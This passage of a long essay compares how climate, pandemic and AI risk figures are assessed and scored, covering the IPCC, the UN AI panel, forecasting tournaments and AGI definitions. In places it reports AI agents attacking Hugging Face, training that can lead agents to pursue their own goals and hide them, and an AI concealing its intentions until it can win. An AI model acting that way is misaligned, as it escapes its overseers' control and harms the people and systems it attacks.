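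If a panel on AI described extinction as "very unlikely", many readers would take the risk to be higher than the panel meant, and could not tell whether it meant 1% or 10%. The panel would do better to give a number and plainly describe the evidence behind it.

Official wording can also make a weak claim look strong. The IPCC's 2007 report on climate impacts said the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. The date had no scientific basis, but it passed review, and the IPCC withdrew the statement only in 2010. An outside inquiry by the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, found that the same report expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence.

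### Pandemics had no such body

No international panel assessed COVID-19 projections before governments used them. British ministers relied on their own scientific advisers, including the modelling group that Graham Medley chaired. American officials combined forecasts from many university teams. The World Health Organization (WHO) collected case numbers, declared an international emergency and gave advice, but didn't produce an agreed projection for governments to plan around. Imperial College London published Report 9 without waiting for peer review.

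An IPCC-style review would have been too slow for COVID-19, because cases that double every three days, as they did in several countries in March 2020, increase about a thousandfold in a month.

The WHO later estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. India's government objected to the method, which put the country's toll at 4.7 million, roughly ten times the official count. The WHO published the figure anyway, so an organisation that answers to governments can sometimes release a number that one of them dislikes.

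Of the three fields, only climate science offers a model for a standing assessment body. It is an awkward model for AI because AI changes much faster than the climate, though more slowly than an epidemic.

### From a 2018 proposal to two bodies

France and Canada proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC, in 2018. It started work in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, a looser group that ran projects and later merged its work with the OECD's. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, revived the idea in the *Financial Times*, calling for an AI equivalent of the IPCC.

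Governments at the November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, in England, commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most cited researchers in AI. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in late 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition. About 30 countries, along with the UN, the European Union and the OECD, nominate advisers who comment on drafts, and the British government provides the secretariat. The experts decide the content without needing governments to approve the text.

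The UN's body is newer and has a more formal mandate. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, through resolution 79/325. According to TradeArabia, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 of them to three-year terms, by a vote of 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against. Bengio also chairs this panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

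The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa told reporters at the launch that the members had written it in about a month and a half, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page says that the next annual report will inform the second session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York in May 2027. The United Nations set up the Dialogue through the same resolution as the panel so that governments could discuss policy separately from the science.

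The panel can also publish short briefs between reports, and has apparently issued one so far. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief on 21 September, about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The IPCC cannot respond to an event that quickly.

### What the AI reports do with numbers

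In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) writes that the gap between AI's abilities and people's means of managing the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it gives no probability of catastrophe and no date for AGI. The panel also uses no scale for likelihood or confidence and adopts no set of scenarios.

The panel cites METR's trend and writes that, if it continues, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. This is a conditional projection, but "soon" is vague. The panel also lists what it expects in the short, medium and long term, ending with systems that improve themselves, but gives no years. The list describes a single path, whereas climate modellers use a set of scenarios.

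The September brief is similarly cautious. The panel neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats its uncertainty as a sign that AI will remain controllable. It considers two readings of the Hugging Face attack. The immediate lesson is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The graver concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they are doing.

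The International AI Safety Report also gives no catastrophe probability or AGI date of its own, and has no equivalent of the IPCC's scales. Its 2025 edition described opinion on loss of control in words: some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. Readers can't tell from these words how far apart the experts are, which is the problem Sherman Kent's colleagues had with "serious possibility." The 2026 edition is a little more specific about progress, drawing on the OECD's four trajectories to 2030 and on forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected.

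| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Hundreds of volunteer scientists | More than 100 experts | 40 appointed members |
| What governments do | Approve the outline and the summary | Nominate advisers who comment | Appoint the members |
| How often | Every six to seven years | About once a year, with updates | Once a year, with briefs |
| Its own probabilities | Yes, for many climate findings | None for catastrophe | None for catastrophe |
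| Confidence scale | Yes | No | No |
| Scenarios | A shared set from climate modellers | Draws on the OECD's | None adopted |

These bodies have good reason not to produce their own probability of extinction. AI experts disagree so widely that a committee would either settle on a range too wide to be useful or hide the disagreement behind a compromise figure. But these bodies could report the spread of existing estimates and describe how weak the evidence for them is.

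The UN panel does report elicited forecasts for economics. It gives forecasts of AI's effect on growth that differ by a factor of ten, and quotes a large survey of economists, AI researchers and superforecasters, including how their median forecast changes if AI progresses rapidly. It notes that most of the disagreement was between people considering the same scenario, because they differed over how labour markets would respond. The panel doesn't explain why it reports elicited numbers for productivity but not for catastrophe. Perhaps its members couldn't agree on the numbers for catastrophe.

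### The cost of six weeks

An assessment of AI can't wait six years, the length of an IPCC cycle. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow between 1,250-fold and 260,000-fold in that time, though these figures shouldn't be taken as a forecast. It will be hard to keep even an annual report current. Ressa said that the panel's figures ran to May 2026. On the same trend, the horizon would be three to eight times longer by May 2027.

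The preliminary report also shows signs of haste. In the main text, the panel gives the survey's median for AI's contribution to American productivity as about 1.2% a year by 2030. A footnote describes the same 1.2% as total productivity growth, from all causes. If the footnote is right and other causes would, hypothetically, have produced growth of 1% a year, AI would add 0.2%, a sixth of the figure in the main text.

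Elsewhere the panel writes that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that hadn't existed in 1940. In the executive summary, the figure is "over 60% of jobs", the starting year is 1945 and the United States isn't mentioned. The panel also misnames the Global Partnership on AI, which began as France and Canada's "IPCC for AI", as a "general purpose AI partnership".

None of these errors affects the main conclusions, but outside reviewers usually catch errors like them. Scientists also left the conditions on the 60% figure out of the summary, much as newspapers do with headline figures. The panel calls the report preliminary and plans wider consultation for the next one. The briefs will probably remain more prone to error than the annual reports, since Oweke notes that they receive less scientific scrutiny, and the panel released the first in an unedited version. Long review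 can also miss errors, as it did with the IPCC's claim about glaciers.

### Should governments have a say?

Oweke writes that assessments need political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility, and that too much or too little government involvement can ruin them. Governments use findings that reflect their circumstances and answer their questions, so they may ignore an assessment they had no part in. But if they are too involved, nobody else will believe the findings.

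Countries disagreed about how much influence governments should have over the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI when they negotiated it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger one in nominating experts, while rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Developing countries had good reason to care, because most of them can't check claims about advanced AI themselves. The panel reports that institutions in the United States and China produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, and that most governments lack the expertise to assess the most capable systems.

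The rich countries largely got their way. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government, and the UN doesn't review or approve their findings. Oweke writes that governments also wanted the panel to be independent of the UN because UN agencies compete for mandates and funding. The staff who help edit the panel's reports answer to the panel on the reports' content.

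At the launch, an AFP journalist asked Bengio whether the panel's refusal to recommend policies would limit it, as only describing the science had once limited the IPCC. Bengio replied that facts are different from preferences and that mixing them distorts the facts. He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example and said people who had seen it had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart.

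His answer combines two separate issues, whether a panel recommends policies and whether governments approve its wording. The IPCC doesn't recommend policies either, and describes its work as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, almost the same phrase that the UN panel uses. The wrangling comes from letting governments approve how the IPCC's summary states the facts. A panel could also make recommendations that no government had approved.

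Government approval would probably do the UN panel more harm than good at the moment. The panel's greatest political weakness is the opposition of the United States, which has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters and most of the leading developers. Line-by-line approval didn't keep the United States in the IPCC, and in the UN panel it would mainly give an unwilling government a chance to delete text. The argument for approval would become stronger if governments ever negotiated limits on AI and needed a description of the risks that none of them could disown.

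### What agreement leaves out

Critics also worry that a body seeking consensus will entrench an early mistake or leave out whatever its members can't agree on. The IPCC's history gives some support to both worries. Its long reliance on a climate sensitivity range of 1.5 to 4.5°C may be an example of the first.

Sea level is a clearer example of the second. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, but left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because scientists didn't understand it well enough to estimate it. This effectively set the least certain and most dangerous part of the problem to zero. The IPCC stated the omission, but it was easy to read 59 cm as the worst case.

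Something similar could happen with AI. Ressa described the preliminary report as the minimum that all 40 members could accept and the floor of the panel's concern. She said the most contested findings had required the most evidence and negotiation. The report's warnings are more credible because sceptical members accepted them too, although the panel doesn't expect each member to endorse every point. But this process also makes the report a poor guide to the most extreme risks. It gives no probability of extinction, but readers can't infer from this that the panel thinks extinction is unlikely, just as readers in 2007 couldn't infer that the ice sheets were stable.

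Having two bodies gives some protection against entrenched mistakes if they work independently, but at present they are not fully independent. Bengio leads both, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its central points, including the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before the evidence is clear or risk acting too late. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that had started separately.

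### Who produces the evidence?

According to Oweke, almost everyone in the negotiations wanted to protect the panel from big technology companies, yet four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American ones. His count doesn't cover companies elsewhere. The Chinese member Wang Jian, for example, founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business.

One of the four is Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind. On the day the panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack, AFP asked her about former AI company employees who had warned that the technology could kill everyone. She replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. There is no sign that her employer influenced her answer, and at the same event Ressa, who has spent years criticising technology companies, also objected to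 talk of killer robots. But anyone who already distrusts the panel can point to Barral's job, and the panel can't prove that it didn't affect her view.

Excluding everyone from industry would leave out many of the people who understand the most advanced systems. Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which companies and civil society would each have their own advisory council, and each working group could include at most three experts with ties to industry. The IPCC relies on a conflict-of-interest policy, which it adopted in 2011 after the InterAcademy Council's inquiry. Its member governments set such rules, but Oweke notes that the resolution creating the UN panel didn't outline a process for setting them.

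The panel's reliance on what AI companies publish is probably a bigger problem than its members' jobs. Forty professors with no ties to industry would still have to rely on the same material. The panel writes that the companies largely design their own safety tests, and that government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Some developers have restricted the release of models that crossed a danger threshold, but each company sets its own threshold and nobody outside the company verifies it.

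The same companies supply many of the forecasts. When a reporter asked Bengio about urgency, he said he was agnostic about whether AI would soon take over its own development, but added that some people inside the companies thought this might be 18 months to two years away. The companies may have the best information, but they also have an interest in the answer. That interest can bias forecasts in different directions, and outsiders can't correct for a bias without knowing its direction. An early date for AGI attracts investors, whereas a high risk of catastrophe might attract regulators or might impress customers with the product's power.

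Climate science has also dealt with forecasters who had a financial stake. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues (2023) examined warming projections that scientists at the oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, made between 1977 and 2003, and found that 63 to 83% of them were accurate. Although its scientists' forecasts were honest and skilled, the company made misleading public statements that cast doubt on climate models. Neither the forecasts nor the statements could distort the IPCC's assessments much, because governments and universities owned the thermometers, satellites and most climate models.

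Drug companies are a closer comparison, because they run most of the trials of their own products and so also produce the evidence others use to judge them. But they register the main trials in advance, and regulators can examine the data on individual patients. The UN panel cites medicines and aviation as industries with the kind of independent assessment that AI lacks. The partial exceptions in AI, such as METR's investigation at Anthropic, still depend on what the company lets outsiders see and publish.

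In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for an international framework for AI risks with credible, independent oversight, as WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports. He also wanted countries to adopt common terms and comparable assessments. Common terms would let a panel put its findings on a shared scale, as the IPCC does, but they would not be enough to check the companies' figures. In July, Ressa asked for independent evaluators and official statisticians to have direct access to data on how AI systems behave in use, which only developers can now see.

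## When can each kind of figure be checked?

A scientific panel can assess the evidence behind a figure, but people find out whether the figure was right only after the date it refers to. Some of the warming projections climate scientists have published are old enough to check.

### Old warming projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with the warming measured after each was published, in most cases up to 2017. Ten were consistent with the measurements, allowing for the uncertainty in both. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

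A projection can miss because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases, or because people emitted more or less than the modellers assumed. Only the first is an error in the physics. To separate the two, the team divided each projection's warming by its increase in forcing, the heat imbalance that greenhouse gases and other pollutants cause. They then scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

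implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing),

where 3.7 watts per square metre is their value for the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. (The result is lower than climate sensitivity because the oceans have not had time to catch up.)

Suppose a model projected 0.3°C of warming per decade, assuming that forcing would grow by 0.6 watts per decade, but forcing grew by only 0.4 watts and the world warmed by 0.2°C. The projected warming rate was 50% too high. Yet both the model and the real climate warmed by 0.5°C per watt, or 1.85°C per doubling of CO2, so the whole error came from the assumed emissions.

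With this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the measurements. The best-known projection that became consistent after the correction is the one James Hansen of NASA presented to the US Congress in 1988. His middle scenario, which he thought the most plausible, gave about 54% more warming than occurred. Its forcing also grew 27% faster than in reality, mainly because he had expected more methane and more halocarbons, which include the refrigerants governments later phased out. Since 1.54 divided by 1.27 is about 1.21, his model warmed roughly 21% too much for a given forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

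Hausfather and colleagues applied the same correction formula to every projection, which guards against using it only to excuse failed forecasts by blaming their assumptions. The correction made some projections look worse. A 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell matched the temperature record as published but failed after correction, because two errors had cancelled out. Like other models of its time, it ignored the delay while the oceans warm, which made it too sensitive, and it left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made its forcing too low.

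The team also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming the temperature would stay the same. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction, so the typical projection was off by a little under a third of the warming that occurred. That accuracy is impressive for the projections of the early 1970s, when many scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades.

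The 17 projections are not all independent, because three of them came from Hansen's 1988 model. Testing a projection also takes a long time. The team left the IPCC's 2007 projections out of their main analysis because ten years of temperatures were too few to separate the trend from natural variation. By that standard, nobody will be able to judge the 2026 scenarios with much confidence before the 2040s. The warming so far also can't show how the climate will behave at 4 or 5°C.

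### Scoring a death forecast every week

Epidemiologists got far more practice. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of deaths from dozens of teams. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models over 79 weeks, mostly on forecasts one to four weeks ahead. The Hub had asked for forecasts that covered everything that might happen, but most teams made assumptions about policy and behaviour, and only seven of the 28 models explicitly allowed behaviour to change.

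The teams gave ranges as well as central estimates, so the score had to favor narrow ranges but penalize those that missed the outcome. Lower scores are better. A 95% range is scored by adding its width to 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. A team that forecasts 800 to 1,200 deaths scores 400 if there are 1,000 deaths, but 2,400 if there are 1,250. A more cautious team that forecasts 600 to 1,400 scores 800 in both cases. The full score combines several ranges with the error of the central estimate.

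Cramer's team compared 27 models with a baseline that predicted as many deaths next week as last week. Nine of the 27 did no better than the baseline. The best, an ensemble that combined all the teams' forecasts each week, had 39% less error than the baseline. Its 95% ranges contained the true number 90% of the time, whereas the worst model's contained it 31% of the time.

Accuracy fell quickly as forecasts looked further ahead. Error was about 76% higher at four weeks than at one week, and roughly three to four times as large at 20 weeks for the two teams that forecast that far ahead in every state. The models tended to forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Hospitals most need a warning just before a wave, so the forecasts were less useful than their good average scores suggest.

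### Scoring a projection whose condition failed

The related Scenario Modeling Hub published conditional projections for four scenarios in each round. In half of the released rounds, an unexpected variant invalidated the scenarios' assumptions before the projection period ended.

Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, compare their approach to the one for climate models. Dividing the error by the change in conditions can work for warming, which is nearly proportional to forcing, but not for epidemics, because a slightly more infectious variant can turn a shrinking epidemic into a growing one. They therefore excluded projections whose conditions had failed, starting with every week after an unexpected variant had caused more than half of infections. This removed 20% of the projected weeks. For the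 remaining weeks, they kept only the scenario or scenarios closest to the actual vaccination rates and variants, which left 31% of the original combinations of scenario and week.

On those, the combined projections of deaths had 58% less error than a baseline that assumed no change. Their 95% ranges contained the true number of deaths 78% of the time, which is below the 95% they should have reached but above the 42% for the typical single model.

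Separating the two kinds of error also helps explain why projections missed the timing and size of the Delta variant's wave in summer 2021. The transmissibility assumed in the scenarios was roughly right, so the error must have come from the models or from something the scenarios didn't specify. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded faster than expected and that people became less cautious after a quiet early summer.

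The team acknowledges that choosing the closest scenarios after the fact is a weakness of the method, since a forecaster can't normally submit four answers and keep the best one. If the models had been accurate and the selection right, the selected projections should have scored best, but in 43% of the comparisons they didn't. Some projections, including Mitchell's, were close to the truth for the wrong reasons. A cleaner test would rerun the old models with the conditions that occurred.

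### Were AI experts too slow?

Most experts who forecast AI capabilities in 2022 underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Three of them covered benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. Superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that AI systems achieved, and experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. An AI system also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to this happening by then, and experts 8.6%.

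If the four results were independent, the chance of all four occurring would be 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 under the experts'. But the results were far from independent, since faster progress in language models would raise all four scores together, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four.

The experts' lead is also weaker evidence of insight than it looks, because experts were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts forecast that 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would be captured directly from the air, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the result was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field,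 and AI happened to progress fast. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a rule that extended the current trend.

Later forecasts were too low again. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems in a set of very hard programming tasks in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier systems had together already solved three. The panel's forecast was therefore about five years off, but the difference was a few problems.

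In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest task, on METR's measure, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Naam's figure of 4 hours for the same model would already be above all three medians.

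People who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* grades forecasts from 421 people surveyed around the start of 2025. Most were early in AI-related careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Value when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
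| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

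Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right and one was too high. The forecasters did worse on real-world measures, predicting half the companies' actual revenue and three times the actual level of public concern. The revenue error is partly due to an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with a current one, they would have predicted about $19 billion.

*AI 2027*, one of the boldest forecasts, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for that year and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. The group was grading its own work, but it had little reason to exaggerate its error, and anyone can use the scenario's numbers to repeat the exercise.

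"Experts underestimate AI" is therefore a fair summary of the tournament and the panel, but a poor rule for correcting the next forecast. It also doesn't show whose AGI forecasts are right. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform people by 2030 were no more accurate on the short-run questions than those who expected it later. Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores correctly and still think benchmarks have little to do with AGI.

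### Has AGI arrived?

A forecast of a benchmark score resolves when somebody publishes the score, while a forecast of AGI resolves when a system meets the question's definition of AGI. In 2024, forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. That question resolves on the results of graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, agree with the 96% but think the definition is so undemanding that the forecast means little for policy. They point out that exam results don't show whether AI will replace workers.

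Metaculus has stricter questions. For "weakly general AI", one system must pass a text-based Turing test, answer questions about ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Turing test has to be of the type used for the Loebner Prize, a competition that has since ended. A system that met all these requirements might still be useless in an office. For the "first general AI system", the requirements include assembling a complicated model car from its instructions, so an AI system that could run a law firm would fail if it couldn't handle physical objects.

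Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours reported in 2025 that the median date for the second question had been about 50 years away in 2020, or around 2070. By the end of 2024 it was 2031. The forecasters had seen ChatGPT in the meantime, so they had good reason to change their minds. But people who weigh evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would already have made it. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that the forecasters were reacting too slowly, although it could also result from changes in who was forecasting. Looking at past revisions is thus a partial check on a forecast whose date is still years away.

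By 2026 researchers disagreed about whether the event had already happened. In February, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that the best language models have general intelligence. They reasoned that it is unfair to expect a machine to be good at everything when nobody expects that of a person. Critics replied that giving humanlike answers doesn't require humanlike understanding. Two months later, the institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050. Everybody was looking at much the same systems, so most of the difference between "already" and 2050 must come from how they defined the event.

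Under the panel's definition, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Nobody could test every occupation, so the question resolves when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists. One question in the 2022 tournament has an even simpler rule. It depends on whether Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

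Letting people judge avoids absurd results like the one about the model car, but forecasters then have to predict what the judges will say. It can also confuse readers. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel, objected that it had misdescribed a question of this kind, and the institute corrected it. A forecaster who expects a quarter of the panel to call progress "rapid" may be almost certain that the majority will call it something else, so the forecast doesn't give rapid progress a 25% chance.

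### One event, one outcome

If humanity survives to 2100, people will learn very little from scoring the extinction forecasts of the 2022 tournament. The AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction, which left a 97% chance of survival. The superforecasters gave 0.38%, which left 99.62%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by a factor of 99.62/97, or about 1.03, so someone who had thought the two groups equally credible would trust the superforecasters very slightly more. Even against a forecast of 50%, survival would favour them only by a factor of about two.

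Scoring hundreds of a forecaster's weather forecasts shows whether the forecaster is well calibrated. Extinction forecasts can't be scored this way, and Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that, for very unlikely events, checking a forecaster's calibration on other questions can't replace scoring.

### The forecaster who never says less than 1%

Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, each forecast a different set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million. F is therefore the better forecaster, but how many forecasts would it take for their scores to show it?

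Under the log score, a forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. For an event whose true probability p is below the floor, F's expected advantage is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

Averaged over p between 0 and ε, this is about ε/4, or 0.0025. Only a fraction ε of all events are this unlikely, and F and G do equally well on the others, so F's average advantage across all events is about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

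The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. F's expected advantage on an unlikely event is (ε − p)², which averages ε²/3. Averaged across all events, the advantage is ε³/3, or about 0.0000003.

Luck easily hides advantages this small. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1 under either rule. Averaging N scores reduces the typical error from luck to √(0.1/N), and F's lead becomes visible only when that is well below the advantage. N must therefore grow with one over the square of the advantage. Leaving out the constants, this gives

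log score: N ≈ 1/ε⁴ = 1/0.01⁴ = 100 million

Brier score: N ≈ 1/ε⁶ = 1/0.01⁶ = 1 trillion.

With the constants included, it takes about 2 billion forecasts to give F a 95% chance of outscoring G under the log score, and about 2 trillion under the Brier score. For comparison, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub had gathered 92 million predictions by May 2022, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, and most of those were closely related to one another.

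The numbers are this large mainly because F and G forecast different events. One of them may get an easier set, and it takes an enormous number of forecasts for that luck to average out. If both forecast the same events, the luck cancels, and their scores differ only on the unlikely events, where their forecasts disagree. The same calculation then gives roughly 100,000 forecasts under either rule. About 1,000 of those would be for events with a true probability below 1%. G would give each of these events a 1% chance, which implies that ten would happen, but only about five would.

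Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this sort of overestimate "simply empirically undetectable". A patient organisation could collect forecasts of a thousand unlikely events, such as bank failures and dam collapses, and find out who exaggerates. This would be much harder for chances of one in a million. A good record on dams also might not carry over to AI, which is the essay's other objection. In its example, someone with an excellent record on elections announces that aliens will land within a year, and nobody should believe them.

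The log score also gives forecasters a reason to behave like G. Anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. Refusing to go below 1% worsens a forecaster's score by only 0.000025 per forecast on average, so it is a sensible precaution for someone who isn't sure of their small numbers. This precaution may make some published probabilities of extinction too high.

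### Scoring forecasters against each other

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. The idea is that careful people who study the same evidence will end up near the truth, so a forecaster who wants to match them should look for the truth too. Researchers tried the method on questions such as the effect of COVID-19 policies, and its forecasts were as good as those from ordinary scoring.

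Narayanan and Kapoor accept that result but doubt that it extends to AI risk. The method works only if effort brings people closer to the right answer and there is no easier way to guess what others will say. The effects of COVID-19 policies showed up in case counts, so forecasters who worked harder could learn more about them. Forecasters who work harder on extinction risk may learn only what their colleagues believe.

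Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for being close to the group's median. If ten forecasters all say 3%, none of them can gain by changing their answer, and the same is true if they all say 20% or 0.01%. They need outside evidence to move towards the right number. The scoring can still reward people for reading and thinking, but if forecasts in the next tournament cluster around the published 2022 medians, that won't show that they are more accurate.

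### Trusting whoever was right about the short run

The tournament's organisers hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose views on long-run risk deserved more weight, but so far it hasn't. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with the probabilities they gave for catastrophe, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

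This could mean that we can learn nothing about AI risk from forecasting skill, or that 38 questions were too few to measure skill. Many of the questions were about things that rarely happen or change slowly, and almost everyone does well on those by predicting no change. The next batch resolves in 2030 and should be a better test.

The experts' better results on the AI questions don't by themselves show that their 3% deserves more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38%. The results count against anyone whose low estimate depended on AI progressing slowly. But results on a mathematics benchmark give a superforecaster no reason to raise a low estimate that was based on expecting people to keep control of powerful AI.

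### Watching for smaller events

Forecasters can also predict events that would come before a catastrophe and can be checked earlier. The institute's panel has done this for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts' median forecast was a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, and they gave it an even chance of happening by 2035 if it happens at all. Together these figures imply about a 31% chance by 2035.

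Such an event might raise a forecaster's estimate of extinction only a little. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 3%, and thinks a smaller disaster is 95% likely by 2050 if extinction is coming later and 60% likely if it isn't. Together these imply about a 61% chance of a disaster, close to the panel's 62%. By Bayes's rule, seeing the disaster multiplies the odds of extinction by 95/60 and raises the 3% to 4.7%. Reaching 2050 without one multiplies the odds by 5/40 and lowers the 3% to 0.4%. The absence of a disaster would be much stronger evidence than its occurrence, because the forecaster already expected one, but that evidence wouldn't be available until 2050.

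These percentages are invented, and people would choose very different ones. Someone who fears an AI system that hides its intentions until it can win might expect no smaller disaster as a warning, and so would learn nothing if none had happened by 2050. Others expect a smaller disaster to frighten governments into action, which could lower the risk of a larger one.

The 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face fell far short of the panel's threshold, so it didn't resolve the question. It could still have been strong evidence for anyone who had written down beforehand how likely they thought such an attack was and how it would change their estimate for that question.

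An event can seem to match a question but fail to meet its exact terms. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. When the US government cut off foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count, because the company had already released them. The ruling follows the question's terms, but people who wanted to know whether governments would step in had still learned most of what they needed from the cutoff.

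The most useful indicators may be ordinary statistics that show how fast AI is changing the world. For example, the panel expects Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow case and 10% in the rapid case, so a person who now thinks the two cases equally likely would put it at 6%. By the early 2030s, such statistics could move that person's estimate most of the way to 2% or 10%, a larger change than most evidence about AI risk can justify. The 2% and 10% figures would still be untested.

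## Which lessons from climate and pandemics apply to AI figures?

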